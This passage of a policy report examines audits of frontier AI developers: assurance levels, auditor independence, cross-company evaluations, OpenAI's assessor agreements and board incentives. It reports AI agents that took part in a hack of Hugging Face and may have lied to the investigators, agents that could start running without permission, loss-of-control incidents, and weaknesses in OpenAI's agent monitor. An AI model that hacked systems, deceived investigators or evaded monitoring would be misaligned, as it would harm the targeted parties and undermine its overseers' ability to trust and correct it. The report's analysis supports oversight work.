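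Even when the model stays the same, the company may give it a new tool or relax a filter. The three-year cycle of an ISO/IEC certificate is far too slow to catch such changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly audits of things that change slowly, such as management, a review after each release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the model's behaviour. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when one stopped being true.

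If every change to a filter automatically cancels a certificate, a company has a reason to delay security fixes or describe large changes as small ones. The self-regulatory body would need to define in advance which changes cancel a certificate, and let urgent fixes go ahead while an auditor checks them.

### Four levels of assurance

Since no audit can check everything, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how much confidence an audit justifies. The table gives their January 2026 estimates of when each level would be ready.

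| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of several versions of one system from outside; some internal papers; the company's own statements | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to models' internals; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
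| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027, if large investments begin soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, if large investments begin soon |

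An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that managers followed the release rules. At AAL-3, they could also conclude that the company had no large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 would suit an arms control treaty, where each side expects the other to cheat.

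Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not think the two higher levels are feasible yet. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models. These organisations benefit from demand for audits, but they also know better than most what auditors can do.

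Neither of the lower levels is designed to catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. In the compliance condition, the chance of detection (d) under an AAL-2 audit might be high for carelessness but very low for a hidden model. Stricter penalties would then make companies more careful but do little to discourage fraud.

The scheme also leaves its strictest independence rules to the higher levels, and it does not require someone other than the company to pay the auditor until AAL-3. But an AAL-1 auditor already takes most of the company's statements on trust, and a fee from the company is another reason not to question them. The results from Gujarat suggest that independent payment matters for ordinary audits too.

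Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1m or more. They estimate that the higher levels cost several million dollars a year.

### Public inspectors or licensed private ones

*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and colleagues, draws on nine auditing regimes in other high-risk industries to decide who should audit frontier AI developers. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most important safety tests, especially those that require looking inside a model, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and checking a developer's claims is expensive. Private auditors under public oversight could handle work that already has a counterpart in other industries, such as audits of management and security. The paper estimates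 that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing, as in nuclear safety.

That division also suits national security. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA's examinations have never produced a national security secret, whereas an AI evaluator soon would. A private body with early access to every leading model would also be an attractive target for foreign spies. A government can vet staff and store classified findings, and it does not depend on developers' dues. But a government can also use its access to pressure a company it dislikes, so it still needs published rules and a court that can enforce them.

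Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market of licensed private regulators. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private firms to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms but could choose which. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the results.

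Hadfield and Clark's plan prevents a developer from leaving the system, and private regulators could pay enough to hire experts. But a developer that can choose its regulator can look for a lenient one. The plan relies on the government to notice poor results, which should work for frequent harms such as customer fraud. With a catastrophe that might happen once in 50 years, however, careless and careful regulators could have identical records for decades. Medicare has a similar system for hospitals, and its competing accreditors often missed serious deficiencies. The government could assign regulators to developers instead, but that would remove much of the competition the plan depends on.

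All of these designs need qualified auditors. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Brundage and colleagues suggest teams that combine skills from several organisations, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. The waiting periods would make the shortage worse at first, because many of the best evaluators have worked for a developer.

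Random assignment also works badly with a short list. If four organisations qualify and two of them advise the developer, only two remain, and each can expect to audit the same developer again soon. As a partial remedy, Desai suggests dividing the work between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and professional auditors, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Professional auditors are much more numerous, so a body could save the scarce technical evaluators for testing models.

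### What developers have allowed so far

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's models. OpenAI explained that each company ran its own internal safety tests on models the other had already released. The tests covered flattery of users, self-preservation, help with misuse and abilities that could undermine oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

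OpenAI and Anthropic criticised each other's models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some concerning behaviour related to misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but weaker at resisting users' attempts to get around the models' training. This is only mild evidence against mutual leniency, because the models were public and an outsider could have exposed a very generous report.

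The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise did not cover GPT-5, which was then unreleased, or either company's security, internal use of AI or promises. Anthropic said it had tested behaviour in simulated settings, not in ordinary use, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. It also argued that no single research team could think of every useful test, which is a good reason for rivals to share their methods even if someone else judges the results.

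In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the reasoning the models write out as they work, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to stop.

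None of the companies had a right to approve the public report, whereas OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the companies could redact their own information, and any of them could have left without METR revealing it. If a company with bad results had left, readers would have seen only the other companies' better results. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement.

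According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator can therefore depend on a company that pays it no fee. When an auditor chooses between honesty and leniency, the future business at stake (B) can consist entirely of access.

The review of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a developer can control even when it cooperates. OpenAI asked METR to conduct the review, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with more than a thousand transcripts and seven agreed questions. Their remit did not include how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix.

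The investigators could not read all the evidence themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had lied to them. A financial auditor would not rely on someone under investigation to summarise the evidence. But the investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI, so future auditors will probably need models from a developer other than the one they are investigating.

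In a separate pilot that summer, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had since fixed the ones that affected the safeguards in use. CNA reports that the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a summary, and the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

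### OpenAI's November agreements

In September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked these agreements to the Accord's requirement for independent assessment.

- Apollo Research will spend four months, with a team of six, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
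- METR will look for harmful behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging whether OpenAI's own tests of finished models are good enough.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors will see some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data. But Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may interview, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. (Its parent organisation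 is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm it. Transluce, by contrast, cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

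The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have far less access than an employee. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agreed. He also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Checking this is the kind of audit that carries over most easily from other industries, and it could embarrass OpenAI without revealing anything about how its models work.

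OpenAI defends the narrow scope by saying that this is a first phase and that nobody has standardised such assessments yet. That is fair, and a narrow study by capable people can find more than a rushed broad one. The defence's credibility will depend on whether later agreements widen the scope, especially after an unfavourable report.

The table compares the main exercises.

| Exercise | Who chose the assessor | Who paid | What the assessor saw | Who controlled publication |
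|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, August 2025 | The two companies | Presumably each company paid for its own tests | Released models, with some safeguards relaxed | Each company published its own findings |
| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | METR and the companies, by agreement | METR takes no payment, but companies supply access | Internal models and non-public information | METR, though companies could redact or withdraw |
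| Hugging Face review, summer 2026 | OpenAI | No payment from OpenAI | Transcripts and staff, within an agreed scope | The investigators, though OpenAI could redact |
| OpenAI's agreements, November 2026 | OpenAI | METR takes no payment; not reported for the others | Selected models, data and employees | The assessors, with limits that differ between agreements |

Lawsuits could narrow later audits. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. An exception for lawsuits kept Arthur Andersen's peer reviewers from examining its Enron audits. An AI body should rule out such an exception from the start, even though developers' lawyers will worry that an auditor's report could help the other side in court.

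### Expelling one of three members

Even after a good audit, a board must decide what to do about the result. Suppose three developers each pay a third of a body's $300m budget, and the board has proof that one of them hid a failed safety test. Expelling that developer would cost the body $100m a year, which a board planning three years ahead would count as a $300m loss.

Suppose that exposure of a cover-up would cost the body $250m because customers and governments would stop relying on it. Even if exposure were certain, expelling the member would cost more, so a board that considered only money would always protect the member.

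The members could agree to keep two years' dues in an irrevocable trust. Expelling a member would then cost the body only the third year's $100m, so the board would do better to expel if the chance of exposure were above 40 percent. Members would have to top up the trust every year, because if they paid for several years at once, the protection would shrink as the money was spent, and a member in trouble could try to delay its case until little was left.

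The membership contract could also require a departing member to pay another year's dues, whether it resigns or is expelled. If the requirement covered only resignation, a member could avoid paying by getting itself expelled. If the board expects to recover 60 percent of the dues after a legal fight, its loss falls to $40m and the threshold to 16 percent. The debt also raises the exit limit, because it makes resigning to avoid a fine more expensive. But developers who foresee this may refuse to join.

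Neither change makes a cover-up easier to discover. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the board still does better to keep quiet. If an outside agency rechecks a random one in five of the body's cases and publishes any cover-up it finds, the chance of exposure rises to 28 percent (the original 10 percent plus a fifth of the other 90), and the board does better to expel the member.

| Safeguards in place | Loss from expulsion | Exposure risk needed | Actual exposure risk | Board's better choice |
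|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300m | None is high enough | 10% | Cover up |
| Two years' dues in trust | $100m | 40% | 10% | Cover up |
| The trust, plus a year's dues owed after exit | $40m | 16% | 10% | Cover up |
| Both, plus outside back-checks | $40m | 16% | 28% | Expel |

The board is more likely to get proof of a violation if an outsider assigns the auditors, though expulsion costs the developer the same either way. Suppose that auditors detect 60 percent of violations, that hiding a failed test is worth $200m to the developer and that expulsion would cost it $500m. If the developer picks an auditor who reports only 30 percent of what it finds, its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.3 × $500m = $90m. That is less than the $200m gain, so the developer hides the test, even though the board would expel it if it had proof. If an outsider assigns auditors who report 80 percent, the expected loss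 rises to $240m, which exceeds the gain, and the developer complies.

With these figures, removing any one of the four safeguards makes cheating worthwhile again. Different figures could make one of them unnecessary, but a body that adopted only the cheapest would probably change very little.

### What no internal design can repair

Unless an outside authority had to approve changes to the charter, the three members could agree to undo all of this by returning the money in the trust, cancelling the debt and replacing the assigner. Prepaid dues also cannot make up for the standing the body loses when it covers only two of the three developers.

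Expelling a developer from the self-regulatory body doesn't stop it from releasing its models. If breaking a rule gives a developer a few months' lead worth $5bn and expulsion costs it $500m, it will break the rule even if the body catches and expels it every time. Only a law, or customers and insurers who refuse to deal with non-members, can make expulsion costly enough. The body has no power over developers that never joined. The Council on Foreign Relations also expects American allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

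Even honest, well-paid auditors cannot report a danger that nobody knows how to measure, or a hidden model that their methods cannot detect. More research may solve these problems, but changing a board's rules cannot. A private body also cannot decide what counts as a state secret, so it may be unable to publish its most serious findings.

Penalties come after a violation. A brokerage can at least partly repay a customer it cheated, but no fine or expulsion will undo the harm if someone uses a released model to make a biological weapon. Preventing that harm would require the legal power to stop the release.
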